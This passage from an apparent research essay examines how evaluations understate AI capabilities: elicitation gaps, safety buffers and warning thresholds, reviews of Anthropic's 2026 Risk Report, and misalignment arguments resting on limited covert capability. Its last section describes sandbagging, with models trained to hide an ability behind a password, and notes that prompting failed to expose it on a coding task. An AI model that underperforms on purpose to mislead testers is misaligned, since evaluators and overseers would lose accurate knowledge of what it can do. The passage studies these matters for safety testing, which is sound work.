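- Telling the agent to work harder each time it submitted an answer failed. In 13 of 15 runs, it declared that it had run out of ideas or reached a plateau, and on average these runs had more than half of their budget left.
- Refusing a final submission until the agent had spent 95% of the budget made it waste scores by testing old prompts again in large batches.
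- Replacing the agent with a fresh copy after each submission, with a summary and the saved files, worked well.
- Shortening the record of earlier work every 40,000 tokens also worked well.

With 1,000 scores, the agent already used nearly the whole budget, but the last two methods still helped. They made it use about 2.4 times as many tokens, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute that the ordinary scaffold left unused. McFadyen and colleagues saw the same problem on SWE-Bench Pro.

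Applying the doubling to other tasks would be a mistake. The successful note revealed that a solution exists and roughly how good it is, which nobody knows about an unsolved problem. The experiment also had only five hidden judges and started from an agent that plainly quit too soon. When Hu and colleagues shortened the record on ProgramBench, scores fell, so even the successful methods don't help everywhere. But a tester who gives a model a generous budget should check whether the model used it. If the model stopped at 40% of the budget, the flat curve beyond that point doesn't show what more work would have achieved.

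### Turning a gap into a margin

Davidson and colleagues conclude from the history of enhancements that safety testers should use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Because the result is a lower bound, a developer leaves a safety buffer by restricting a model at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous, so that the model remains safe even after somebody improves it.

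A buffer can make tasks easier to pass or require fewer passes. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and set the warning level at passing half of the tasks. The 10% threshold allows for a good deal of repeated sampling. If attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs about 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. But a task with a 1% success rate would count as failed, although about 230 attempts would give the same chance.

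The S-curve offers a rough way to see how large a buffer has to be. Let d be the score that would count as dangerous and g the largest later gain that the developer wants to cover. The warning level w is then

w = σ(ln(d / (1 − d)) − g)

For d = 50%, this becomes 1/(1 + e^g). Applied to the gains above, it gives:

| Gain to cover | g | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| METR's scaffold for GPT-4 | 0.36 | 41% |
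| GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified | 0.74 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, low to high elicitation | 1.2 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Olympiad | 2.38 | 8% |
| GPT-4o on ARC-AGI | 2.66 | 7% |

None of these gains comes from a test of dangerous abilities, so the warning levels only illustrate the trade-off. A level of 41% would have missed every later surprise, while a level of 7% would restrict many models that never become dangerous. A 7% success rate is also hard to measure, because on a test with 50 tasks it is three or four successes, which a lucky run could produce. No warning level above zero would catch a model like Gemma-3-1B in Qu's experiment, which failed every test problem and then solved nearly half after further training.

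A large buffer is easier to justify when the developer can't correct a mistake. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller buffer if they watch how customers use a model through its programming interface and can block a risky enhancement when it appears. Developers can't do this once the weights are public or stolen. Rules based on the size of training runs miss most enhancements, which use too little compute to trigger them.

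METR's example protocol for evaluations also recommends a margin, and it separates later gains made by the developer before the next round of tests from those made by outsiders, who may improve the model too, particularly if they steal the weights. A testing schedule can limit the developer's gains. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of further training and elicitation work. No such schedule limits outsiders' gains. A margin that covers six months of progress is reasonable for a model that the developer will retest or withdraw, but much too small for published weights, which people can keep improving for years.

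Developers have also made rules for the tests themselves. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asked testers to approximate what an adversary could get out of the model by using the strongest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version that rarely refuses. This helps testers avoid underestimating the model because of weak elicitation, but it can't account for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Good elicitation therefore reduces the safety margin a developer needs but doesn't eliminate it.

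### When the safety argument is that the model can't do it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on such estimates. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, and its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) is the most formal. The first claim in that case is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act against the company without detection. The first limitation the report lists is that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

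In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the evidence that training had given the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

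An argument from limited capability has the form

M + G < D

where M is the capability that the tests measured, G is the elicitation gap and D is the capability that a catastrophe would require. A low M isn't enough. Without some upper limit on G, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if every measurement is correct.

How much G needs to cover depends on who would do the eliciting. A misaligned model inside a company has the scaffold, tools and compute that the company gives it, so G doesn't need to include everything an outside expert could build over several years, which makes a bound easier to defend. But an agent that can write software can also improve its own scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini did this, although it had labelled examples, which a model planning sabotage would mostly lack. For stolen weights, G has to cover further training by skilled people, which has produced gains several times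 larger than those from scaffolds.

M is also becoming harder to estimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, so METR concluded that the tasks couldn't provide that bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend from earlier models and on additional information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

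If a test can't set an upper limit on what a model can do with the scaffold tested, it can't set one for the same model with a better scaffold. Using the trend across models instead helps only if the elicitation gap has stayed about the same from one model to the next. A new scaffold or training method could change the gap for models already in use.

A buffer can also run out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. Such a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives, so a model can cross it while risk is still low, but the distance between M and D is then small enough for an error in G to matter. A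 developer in that position needs to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about the model's aims, which are the parts of the misalignment case that Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

### Models that may withhold ability

So far, G has meant ability that testers failed to bring out. A model might also do worse on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. More tokens or better tools might not help then, because the model could waste them.

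Testers usually look for a model's limits by training it on good solutions. If it still fails, they conclude that it can't do the task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists several ways this inference could go wrong. A model might do a task better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations, so training on the demonstrations would understate its ability. Training might need more examples than the testers have. With some network designs, a model might also pick up skills while it works that ordinary training can't reproduce. The concern about demonstrations is realistic, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero became good at competition mathematics without any demonstrations. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question.

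*The elicitation game* tested elicitation methods on models that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Since the researchers knew what each model could do, they could check which methods recovered the hidden ability. They also made the hiding more robust with circuit-breaking, which trains the network so that its internal processing is disrupted when the password is absent. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training worked against the more robust models.

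Researchers trained these models to hide their abilities, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to expose. The result still matters for outside testers, who often have only API access and can't retrain the model. If a model hid a coding ability this way, testers could try every prompt in the study and still see it fail, while anyone who stole the weights could recover the ability by training.
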